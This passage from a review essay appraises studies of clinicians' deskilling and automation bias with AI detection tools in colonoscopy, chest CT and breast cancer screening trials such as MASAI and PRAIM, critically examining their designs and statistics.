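The other two studies removed the tool completely. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 Norwegian endoscopists work without CADe, then with it, and then without it again. In *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) recruited three senior radiologists who had used AI to look for nodules, small spots in the lungs, for about 26 months. They stopped using it and reread 980 chest CT scans that they had first reported before they had AI, then read the same scans again after three months without it.

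The Polish and Japanese studies measured the ADR. The Norwegian study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which the national registry records without waiting for a pathology result. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means the odds of finding something fell after the readers had used the tool.

| | Poland | Japan | Norway, experienced group | Chest CT |
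|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 19 endoscopists | 53 endoscopists | 6 endoscopists | 3 radiologists |
| Unaided examinations | 1,443 | 2,356 | 2,120 | 980 scans, each read three times |
| How the tool was off | On some days | In half the rooms | Completely | Completely |
| Measure | ADR | Trend in ADR | Polyp of 5 mm or more | Any reported nodule |
| Before | 28.4% | Used only to group the doctors | 28.3% | 37.8% |
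| After | 22.4% | No decline over three years | 27.2% | 26.5%, then 43.2% three months later |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | None comparable | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 0.60 (0.53–0.67), then 1.25 (1.12–1.40) |

### What kind of evidence the Polish study is

The Polish study took place inside a randomised trial, but its finding about skill comes from comparing unaided colonoscopies before and after CADe arrived, which was not a randomised comparison. The four clinics belonged to the ACCEPT trial, which switches CADe on or off according to the date. This allows a fair comparison between colonoscopies with and without CADe in the same months. Zhou (2025), in a summary for the American College of Gastroenterology, correctly describes the design of the skill study as retrospective and observational.

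The clinics also never withdrew the tool, which was still running on other days, and every endoscopist in the study had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, nonetheless describes a fall in the adenoma detection rate "after CADe withdrawal, especially among less experienced endoscopists".

Japanese and Norwegian groups also looked directly for a loss of unaided skill in colonoscopy and did not find it. Sánchez's review does not report these findings, although both were out by the time he updated his search in August 2026. The Polish study is the only colonoscopy study of unaided skill that he appraised, though he does treat its result as a weak signal.

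### Other changes at the Polish clinics

The Polish endoscopists found an adenoma in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without CADe in the second period. At the earlier ADR, they would have found one in about 184, or about 39 more patients.

More of the patients in the later period were men (45.4%, up from 38.0%), which should have raised the ADR, and they were slightly younger (a median of 59 years, down from 62), which should have lowered it. These differences seem to have roughly cancelled out, because adjusting for age, sex and alarm symptoms moved the odds ratio only from 0.70 to 0.69. Budzyń and colleagues also argue that more frequent sedation should have raised the ADR, but in their own data the ADR was almost the same with sedation (25.9%) as without it (25.1%).

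A more serious problem is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics gave the free slots to patients on their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have been no busier, since these patients replaced people who would have come for screening. But patients who had been waiting for months may differ from those the clinics examined in the autumn, and the reason for the examination is unknown for 37% of the unaided colonoscopies. The researchers also can't rule out that the doctors were hurrying, because the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out.

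The colonoscopies with CADe don't help much in choosing between explanations. Their ADR was 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% without CADe in the same months but lower than the 28.4% before CADe arrived. This could be because CADe made the doctors worse at unaided detection and then made up for part of the loss, or because the later patients had fewer adenomas and CADe helped a little.

If the loss is real, it affects how to read randomised trials of CADe. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in those trials may have done worse than usual without CADe because they were using it on other patients. In Poland, CADe appears to add 2.9 points to detection when compared with unaided colonoscopies in the same months, but detection with CADe was 3.1 points lower than in unaided colonoscopies before it arrived.

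The fall was very uneven across the clinics:

| Clinic | ADR before CADe | Unaided ADR after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean may explain the large falls at the two clinics that started highest. A clinic with an unusually good autumn will probably do less well in the winter, with or without AI. Likewise, a clinic with an unusually poor autumn should have improved. Neither of the two clinics that started lower did, so regression to the mean is a better explanation for the differences between clinics than for the overall fall.

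A few doctors also account for much of the result. The ADR of the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The women performed 27% of the later unaided colonoscopies but account for about 26 of the 39 missing detections. There is no obvious reason why CADe would affect women more, so something else may have changed in their work or patients. The statistical model allows endoscopists to start at different levels but apparently not to change by different amounts, so the published interval is probably too narrow for predicting what would happen to another group of doctors.

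The missing adenomas also seem to have been mostly the less dangerous kind. Doctors found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas, the ones more likely to become cancer, per colonoscopy before CADe and 0.063 after. They found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. This is only mildly reassuring, because advanced adenomas are rare and the data are compatible with a fall of nearly half in the number found per colonoscopy.

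### A tool that is off for a day or for months

Pedersen and colleagues suggest why they found no significant loss when the Polish study did. The Polish doctors worked without CADe on some days but still used it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss might therefore fade once the tool is gone. Yuichi Mori, an endoscopist at the University of Oslo, co-authored both studies, so the differing results don't come from rival groups.

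The timing in Norway fits this explanation. On average, the experienced endoscopists performed their final unaided colonoscopies about four months after their colonoscopies with CADe. If their performance dipped for a few weeks after they stopped using the tool, results from the later weeks would have hidden most of the dip.

But unaided detection did not decline among the Japanese doctors, who, like the Polish doctors, kept switching between working with and without CADe. If having the tool on some days were enough to lower a doctor's unaided performance on others, theirs should have fallen too.

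The Japanese study would have missed some kinds of skill loss, though. Okumura and colleagues tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total that shows when a success rate changes. In a simple version with a target of 25%, each colonoscopy that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 to the total, and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.25. The total stays level if a doctor finds adenomas in 25% of colonoscopies. It rises by 5 per 100 colonoscopies if the rate is 30% and falls by 5 if it is 20%.

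This method is good at showing a gradual decline, but the main outcome was the change in ADR over three years of CADe use, so a sudden drop in the first weeks followed by a slow recovery could look like learning. Doctors may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. Pedersen and colleagues raise this objection, which also applies to their own study. The Japanese study had no group of doctors who never used CADe, so it can't show how much its doctors would have improved without it.

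The results also differed by doctors' starting ADR. Those with an ADR of at least 25% before CADe improved in their unaided colonoscopies, while those who started lower showed no significant change. Regression to the mean should have pulled the first group's ADR down and the second group's up, which makes the first group's improvement more impressive but could also have hidden a small loss in the second.

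The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out that all the patients came from one centre and that the team included developers of the CADe system. It still calls the study the "first robust evidence" that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists, which is too strong for a study without a group never exposed to CADe. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) more modestly describes the study as non-randomised.

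### The cancers in the Japanese study

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, also note that doctors in the Japanese data found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer when working without CADe. They suggest that CADe may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial polyps. This harm would occur while the tool is on, so it isn't evidence of deskilling.

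In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group argues that the numbers were small and that unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely explanation. The cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, so doctors should have had little trouble seeing them with or without CADe.

The percentages in this exchange probably exaggerate the difference. Okumura's group gives the rate of high-grade adenomas as 4.6% without CADe and 3.0% with it, but the counts are 79 and 72, which are nearly equal given that each group had 2,356 patients. The percentages make sense if they are shares of all the growths that doctors found, because CADe adds many small ones to the total. The number of cancers does differ, with 31 without CADe and 16 with it, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

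The explanation Okumura and colleagues prefer is plausible, but it weakens the reassuring result about skill. They had matched the two groups of patients on recorded characteristics. If the matching still left one group with nearly twice as many cancers, it may also have left that group with more adenomas. Unaided detection could then look better than it was, particularly if the difference grew over the three years.

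### How large a loss the Norwegian result allows

The Norwegian finding is often easier to cite than to interpret, because "no significant change" can mean that nothing happened or that the study was too small to detect it. The interval for the experienced endoscopists runs from 0.76 to 1.12. To see what this means for patients, the odds ratio has to be turned back into a detection rate:

new rate = (odds ratio × old odds) ÷ (1 + odds ratio × old odds)

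An odds ratio of 0.76 would lower the old detection rate of 28.3% to about 23%, while 1.12 would raise it to about 31%. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of about five percentage points to a gain of about two.

The Polish interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89, so it overlaps the Norwegian interval between 0.76 and 0.89. An odds ratio of 0.8, which would mean a loss of about four percentage points from the Norwegian starting rate, fits both studies. A test of the difference between the two odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07. This is some evidence that the effects differed, but it is far from showing that one study found a loss and the other ruled it out. The comparison is also rough because the two studies counted different things.

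Pedersen and colleagues planned their study to detect a five-point change, the improvement they expected from CADe. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a three-point fall, they would have needed about 3,400 colonoscopies in each phase, but the experienced group performed just over 1,000.

The individual results suggest a slightly larger fall than the published totals. If each experienced endoscopist had kept the same detection rate as before CADe, the group would have found polyps in about 303 of its 1,045 final colonoscopies (29.0%). It found them in 284 (27.2%). The fall is 1.8 points rather than the published 1.1 because endoscopists with higher rates did a larger share of the work at the end. It is still small enough to be chance, and three of the six endoscopists improved.

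The Norwegian study might have missed a loss for two more reasons. Experienced endoscopists gained nothing from CADe while it was on, finding polyps in 26.7% of colonoscopies compared with 28.3% before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to the software, and doctors who pay little attention to a tool have little reason to become dependent on it. The study also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm. The fall in the chest CT study was mainly in nodules of 5 mm or less, and the Polish endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas as before. If people mainly stop noticing small lesions, the Norwegian study would miss it.

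Tiny polyps matter less, however, so a loss confined to them would be much less worrying for patients than the Polish study's headline result suggests.

### Lost ability or reduced effort

A reader who performs worse without a tool may have lost the ability to find things or may be trying less hard. Ability is what a reader can find with care and enough time, and effort is how much of that ability they use on a particular case. Either kind of decline counts as deskilling, but the difference matters for control, which requires first that the reader really looks at the case and second that they can spot an error. A reader who tries less hard may not meet the first condition, while one who has lost ability may look carefully and still not meet the second.

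Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to have lost enough ability in three months to explain the Polish result. The endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies in their careers, and they performed an average of 39 of the analysed ones with CADe, plus some that the researchers excluded. Bainbridge's argument about fading skill concerns people who stop doing the task, but these endoscopists still worked without CADe on nearly half of the analysed cases in the second period.

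Effort could fall much faster than skill. Budzyń and colleagues propose that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they make decisions without it. This explanation is about effort, although they also describe the result as an effect on the endoscopists' "capability". They measured neither effort nor capability directly.

Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, gastroenterologists at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, give a more specific account in a letter about the study. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less when CADe was on, and they conclude that doctors may start looking for the tool's markings instead of polyps. A doctor with this habit might keep waiting for markings when the tool is off. But the experiment only compared eye movements with and without CADe, so it can't show that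 the habit persists.

A third possibility is that doctors shift their effort to other tasks. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study. If CADe reliably points out polyps, a doctor might focus less on scanning every frame and more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel or judging which growths matter. They argue that this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the tool fails.

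The Polish data offer little support for this hopeful interpretation. If the doctors had used the attention that CADe freed well, their detection rate with it should have exceeded their earlier unaided rate, and it didn't. The number of advanced adenomas found in unaided colonoscopies didn't rise either. But doctors may need longer than three months to reorganise how they work, and the ADR doesn't measure whether they make better decisions about which polyps to remove.

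In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and the other correspondents, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real. They also agree with Levartovsky and Kopylov that the loss might be larger for sessile serrated lesions, which are flat, harder to recognise than ordinary adenomas, and not counted in the Polish study's adenoma detection rate.

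### The recovery in the chest CT study

Of the four studies, only the chest CT study followed readers from long AI use through their first unaided readings to a later recovery. When the three radiologists reread their old scans without AI, they reported nodules on 260 of the 980 scans, down from 370 in their original reports. Three months later, they reported nodules on 423.

The first drop is hard to interpret because the original reports were part of routine care. When writing them, the radiologists were responsible for a patient and may have known why the doctor had ordered the scan. In the study, they had only the images, and nobody's treatment depended on what they wrote. A radiologist might well mention a tiny spot in a real report but ignore it in a study.

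This can't explain the later rise, because the radiologists read the same scans under the same conditions both times. Something about the radiologists must have changed in those three months. They may have looked more carefully once they were used to working without AI, or unaided work may have restored a lost ability. They may also have remembered some of the scans, or guessed what the researchers were looking for.

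The radiologists rebounded to 43%, well above the roughly 38% they would be expected to return to if they had simply regained lost ability. This suggests that they had changed how hard they looked or how readily they called a small spot a nodule, either of which can change without a change in ability.

Wu and colleagues had no reference standard, so nobody knows how many of these nodules were real. The radiologists may have missed many nodules at the second reading, or reported many harmless specks at the third. The researchers could still find out by asking a panel of other radiologists to mark the nodules on the same 980 scans. If the third reading contained more true nodules than the second and no more false ones, the radiologists had become better at finding nodules. If both rose, they had mainly become more willing to report them.

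Even a temporary drop in skill matters when a hospital's software breaks down, because a radiologist's later recovery doesn't help patients scanned during the outage. Wu and colleagues warn of a vulnerable period when AI is unavailable, and their results suggest that readers could be at their worst on the first day without it.

Researchers could separate effort from ability more directly by testing readers without the tool after they had used it for a year. Half would take the test as part of their normal work, and the other half would be told that it was a test of skill and given as much time as they wanted. If the second group performed as well as before they had the tool, their ability would be intact. For colonoscopy, researchers could also record unaided examinations and run CADe on the video afterwards. If a polyp appeared on the screen and the doctor didn't react, that would suggest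 a failure of attention or recognition. A polyp that never came into view would suggest a problem with how the doctor moved the camera.

Budzyń and colleagues recommend a randomised crossover trial, which would deal with the problem of order. Some doctors would begin with the tool and others without it, and then they would swap. The seasons, the waiting lists and the doctors' growing experience would then affect both groups alike. But if the effects of using the tool persist after the swap, the unaided periods would have to be long enough to show whether performance recovers.

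### Learning with the tool on

Trainees who use a tool may never acquire the skill that experienced doctors could lose. The Norwegian study included seven less experienced endoscopists, who had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when the study began. They found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of colonoscopies before CADe was introduced, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed.

The seven endoscopists' apparent lasting gain comes almost entirely from a change in who performed the colonoscopies. The group's overall detection rate kept more than half of the improvement in the last phase, but three of the seven, who had all started with below-average rates, performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in that phase. If every endoscopist had kept their original rate, the group would have found polyps in about 170 of the 476 final colonoscopies, and it actually found them in 173.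 The odds ratio that accounts for who performed the colonoscopies is therefore only 1.03.

This could mean that using the tool neither improved nor harmed the endoscopists' skills. But the final phase came about 17 months after the first, on average, and endoscopists at this stage might have been expected to improve with practice, so the tool may have held them back. We can't tell without a comparison group that trained for the same time without CADe.

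A study in Kraków did have such a group. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three endoscopists trained with CADe to three trained without it. Each trainee had to perform at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers then examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies each performed without AI after training.

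| First 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each | Trained with CADe | Trained without CADe |
|---|---|---|
| ADR | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Sessile lesions found | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Advanced adenomas found | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Withdrawal time | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

This is the opposite of never-skilling. Orzeszko and colleagues think the frequent alerts, including false ones, taught trainees to inspect the bowel thoroughly. The longer withdrawal time fits this explanation, although withdrawal times were missing for 38% of colonoscopies. If they are right, CADe may have built a habit of effort in beginners, though the Polish study suggests it weakened that habit in experts.

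However, the study compares only three trainees with three others. Endoscopists' ADRs vary widely, and Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' ADRs ranged from 14% to 36%. If doctors' true rates typically vary by about five points around the average, two groups of three doctors would often differ by four points or more by chance, even if each doctor performed thousands of colonoscopies. The published interval for the gain in ADR, 2.9 to 7.6 points, looks precise because it reflects variation among the 6,000 patients but not among the six doctors. The trainees also had different mentors and were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of training.

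The study better supports a weaker claim, that training with CADe did not prevent the three doctors from becoming competent. As a group, they had an ADR well above the recommended minimum of 25% when they worked without it.

There is less evidence from radiology. Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, asked eight residents at a hospital in Brescia to score lung damage on 150 chest X-rays from patients with COVID-19. They scored each of six lung zones from 0 to 3, for a total of up to 18. The residents scored 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with AI available on request and 50 with the AI's scores always in view. When the AI was optional, they asked for its help on 70% of the X-rays.

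The residents made smaller errors with AI and agreed with each other more. A standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.67 without AI to 0.81 when the AI's scores were always visible. Savardi and colleagues also report that the residents were resilient to deskilling, meaning that the residents did not fully follow the AI when it was badly wrong. When the AI's total score was off by more than three points, the residents' errors stopped growing with the AI's error.

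By the study's own standard, that resilience was limited. Five expert radiologists had agreed that an error of up to two points was acceptable. On the X-rays where the AI was off by more than three points, the residents were off by an average of 2.75 to 2.88. Some of those X-rays may have been difficult for anyone, and no resident scored the same X-ray both with and without AI, so it isn't clear how much of their error the AI caused.

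More importantly, the study tests whether residents defer to the AI, not whether they learn from it. A resident who follows a wrong score displayed by the AI may still be learning, and one who rejects it may be relying on skills acquired before the AI was introduced. To measure learning, the researchers would have needed to test the residents on new X-rays without AI some weeks later, and compare them with residents who had practised without AI.

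## Prospective screening trials: better outcomes with less human reading

A screening programme can find more cancers with an AI tool even if the tool makes its radiologists worse at reading mammograms without it. To learn whether women do better with the tool, researchers have to use it on real patients and wait to see who turns out to have cancer. Several groups began doing this in 2021 and 2022, and some also used the tool to set how many people would read each mammogram.

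### The MASAI trial

MASAI was the first randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening. It ran at four sites in south-west Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022 and enrolled 105,934 women. After each woman's X-ray, software randomly assigned her to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara, the AI tool used in the Dutch-led eye-tracking experiment (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

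Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. Radiologists knew the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above the tool also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to read the mammogram before switching the marks on. They had instructions to recall every woman in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group to read.

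Lång and colleagues wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI" rather than try to prevent automation bias. Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms when they know that cancer is unlikely, and miss fewer cancers when they know that it is likely. Theory predicts that they will adjust their effort in this way, and any cancers they miss as a result should be ones with low AI scores.

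The results come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
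| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

### Why interval cancers matter most

Finding more cancers at screening isn't always good for women, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and a more sensitive method finds more of those too. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Lång and colleagues cite reviews in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had already looked highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram. If AI led radiologists to miss dangerous cancers, many of them should later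 appear as interval cancers.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. In this design, researchers decide in advance how much worse the new method may be, then check whether the confidence interval rules out anything beyond that limit. They use it because failing to find a difference in an ordinary trial doesn't prove that two methods are equally good. Lång and colleagues set the limit at 20% more interval cancers, weighing the harm against the reading saved. At the control group's rate, that would be about 350 more interval cancers per million women screened.

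There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that interval was just below the limit of 1.2, so AI-supported screening narrowly met it. Two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper end past 1.2, according to a standard approximation that reproduces the published interval.

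News reports presented the result as a reduction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reported that AI cut cancer diagnoses in the years after screening by 12%. That is the best single estimate, but a difference at least this large would appear about 41% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes (43, compared with 59), which is encouraging but could also be due to chance.

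The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but some of it may come from cancers that would never have caused harm. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, but their group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next round without AI, and screening is meant to find such cancers early. Others may be harmless, but they raise sensitivity just as much. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive grade of in situ cancer (cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue), which makes it less likely that harmless cancers account for most of the gain.

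MASAI is strong evidence that radiologists using Transpara did at least about as well as two radiologists without it, with a little over half the reading. That is a very good result for a health service short of radiologists.

### What the radiologists added in MASAI

Lång and colleagues' interim analysis of the first 80,000 women shows where the cancers were. It covers 244 cancers in the AI group.

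| Risk score | Examinations | Human readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 |

The trial's radiologists read about 5,000 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 for each cancer they found, roughly as many mammograms as most of them read in a year. Reading the mammograms may not explain all six cancer detections, because radiologists also recalled women who reported symptoms such as a lump. Symptoms accounted for 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9.

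If nobody had read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 7, six fewer cancers would have been detected in the AI group, leaving 238, compared with 203 in the control group. Scaled up to the whole trial, the loss would be about eight. If all eight had surfaced as interval cancers, the AI group would have had 90 interval cancers, compared with 93 in the control group. The estimate would still have slightly favoured AI, but the confidence interval is so wide that the trial would not have met its non-inferiority limit.

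MASAI's main results would therefore have looked much the same whether radiologists checked the low-scoring scans carefully or hardly at all. The six cancers they found in those scans show that they checked at least some of them, but calculating a catch rate would also require the number of low-scoring cancers they missed.

Radiologists often rejected alarms. Across the whole trial, they recalled only 38.9% of the women in the riskiest group, although they had been told to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Lång and colleagues concluded that the scores and marks had not introduced a harmful automation bias, because the false positive rate had not changed. But that rate only measures whether readers follow wrong alarms. Readers who trusted a wrongly low score would miss cancers instead. The Nottingham readers also handled false alarms well, but they missed cancers that their tool failed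 to mark.

The gain in cancer detection from AI seems to have grown during the trial. It was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial, which implies that among the last 26,000 or so women, radiologists found about 94 cancers with AI and 59 without. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the tool and perhaps trusting it more, since they saw the results of their recalls. The change could be due to chance, and late-confirmed cancers from the earlier period may have inflated the later count. If trust did grow, it seems to have helped in this period. Lång and colleagues nevertheless warn that good trial results could encourage over-reliance, and that the harm from automation bias could increase over time.

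Another possible source of bias is that the control group's radiologists used AI in their other sessions. If this had made them worse at reading without it, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect happened to the Polish endoscopists, the trial would have exaggerated AI's benefit. There is little sign of this, since the control group's radiologists found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, close to the programme's rate of about 5 per 1,000 before the trial. But they still practised regularly without AI, which they would no longer do if the programme used it for everyone.

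### PRAIM and the radiologists who chose their own software

PRAIM, a German study, covered more than four times as many women as MASAI and recorded far more about how radiologists responded to the tool. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could use either an ordinary viewer or one with an AI system called Vara. A woman belonged to the AI group if at least one of her readers used the AI-supported viewer. Some of the paper's authors worked for the company that makes Vara.

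Vara tagged the least suspicious examinations, about 57% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had a "safety net", an alert that appeared only after a radiologist had called the mammogram normal. The alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

The software showed radiologists the safety net only after they had formed an opinion, an order that CAD users had only been instructed to follow. But radiologists could see the normal tag before they opened the images.

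Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a gain of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls did not increase. More than half of the gain was in situ cancer, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rise in invasive cancer, from 4.8 to 5.2, could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have data on interval cancers, so it isn't clear how many of the additional cancers would have become dangerous.

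These rates are also estimates from a statistical model, because PRAIM was not randomised. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged normal in the AI-supported viewer and then switched to the ordinary one for the rest, which left the AI group with easier mammograms and fewer cancers. The raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for the imbalance by giving most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read in either viewer, given the tag and the radiologists reading. A check with a placebo in place of AI produced almost no effect, as it should have. The correction is reasonable, but it can't remove differences that nobody recorded.

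### How German radiologists responded to alerts

The safety net showed radiologists 2,233 alerts on mammograms they had just called normal. They accepted 1,077 (48%). After further review, they recalled 541 of the women whose alerts they had accepted, and 204 had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other reader may already have flagged some of them.

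Radiologists therefore accepted some alerts and rejected others, and conferences rejected about half of those that radiologists accepted. It isn't known how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to a real cancer, but Eisemann and colleagues planned to find out through two to three years of follow-up. If almost none did, the radiologists spared many healthy women a recall, but if many did, the human check made the system worse.

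Conferences of radiologists in Stockholm were much more sceptical of AI. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and Lunit's software each assessed the same mammograms, and a conference discussed any that at least one of the three had flagged. Researchers could therefore work out what would have happened if the software had replaced one radiologist. According to Eisemann and colleagues, this would have found 4% more cancers with 4% fewer recalls than two radiologists.

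AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports what the conferences did with the flags, in a study of 54,991 women:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Share recalled | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| Both radiologists and AI | 82.6% | 34.2% |

For every 1,000 mammograms that only the AI had flagged, the conference recalled 46 women and found about ten cancers. For every 1,000 that only one radiologist had flagged, it recalled 142 and found about five. The conference was about three times as likely to recall a woman when the flag came from a radiologist, although it found about twice as many cancers by following up the AI's flags. This resembles the automation neglect that Agarwal and colleagues measured with chest X-rays.

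The investigators point out that mistrust may not be the reason. Cancers that only the AI flags may be harder for people to see, and a conference is unlikely to recall a woman for something it cannot see. The conference may also have chosen the few AI flags that looked most convincing, in which case recalling more women would have found fewer cancers per recall. Interval cancers would show how many flags it wrongly dismissed.

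### Cancers among examinations tagged normal

PRAIM's most useful data on deference concern the mammograms that the AI classified as normal. The software scored every mammogram in the study, so we can compare how radiologists handled these examinations in the two viewers.

| AI-normal examinations | AI-supported viewer | Ordinary viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to conference | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
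| Women recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Women who had a biopsy before surgery | 82 (5.3 per 10,000) | 86 (8.0 per 10,000) |
| Cancers found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

Radiologists sent examinations the AI had labelled normal to conference just as often with the AI-supported viewer as with the ordinary one, so they can't have accepted the AI's label every time. But with the AI-supported viewer they found cancer in these examinations only a little over half as often. They found 20 cancers, compared with about 36 expected at the ordinary viewer's rate.

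Deference could produce this pattern. A radiologist who has seen the tag might still question obvious oddities, most of them harmless, but search less carefully for the faint signs of a real cancer. The recalls partly fit this explanation, since 7.4% of them led to a biopsy with the ordinary viewer and 4.3% with the AI-supported one.

This comparison is weak evidence. It rests on 45 cancers, and chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in 20. More importantly, radiologists chose which viewer to use. The ordinary viewers had features that helped with difficult cases, such as enlarging all four images at once, so a radiologist who noticed something odd might have switched to one. The cancer would then count in the right-hand column even though the radiologist had not deferred to the AI. Women in the AI group also had dense breasts more often (36% versus 31%), which makes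 cancers harder to see.

Other features of the study could have hidden some deference. Radiologists who used the ordinary viewer may already have seen the normal tag in the worklist. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two readers used AI, so the other could still catch a cancer without having seen the tool's result. The comparison is a good reason to run a randomised test, but it is too weak to estimate how much the tag affected anyone.

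Even if deference explains all 16 missing cancers, the women in the AI group came out ahead, because 204 cancers followed accepted alerts. This is the same trade-off as in the break-even calculation for reader experiments, and here the gain is more than ten times the loss.

### Sixteen seconds

Radiologists using the AI-supported viewer took a median of 16 seconds to read an examination tagged as normal, 30 seconds for one without a tag or an alert, and 99 seconds when the safety net was involved. Eisemann and colleagues present this as a better use of time, but it could equally be evidence of less careful checking. Mammograms that the AI tags as normal are presumably easier for people too, so radiologists might have read them quickly without any tag. The study could not measure reading times in the ordinary viewer, so the tags' effect on reading speed is unknown.

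The average was higher, at 39 seconds, because a few examinations took much longer. At that speed, reading all 154,891 AI-normal examinations once would take about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours for each of the 20 cancers. Finding those cancers also meant recalling 95 women for each one, compared with about seven per cancer in the AI group as a whole.

Eisemann and colleagues simulated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations the AI had marked normal. Radiologists' workload would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher when people read every examination.

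So radiologists' reading of more than half of all examinations accounts for less than one percentage point of the gain. The simulation may understate the value of this reading, because it counts only cancers found at screening. If the normal tag made radiologists less careful, the total leaves out some cancers they could have found. The simulation also assumes that the AI will keep working as well as it did in the study. Both limits weaken the argument for stopping this reading, which is that the radiologists' time could do more good elsewhere.

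### A trial with no human reader for low-risk examinations
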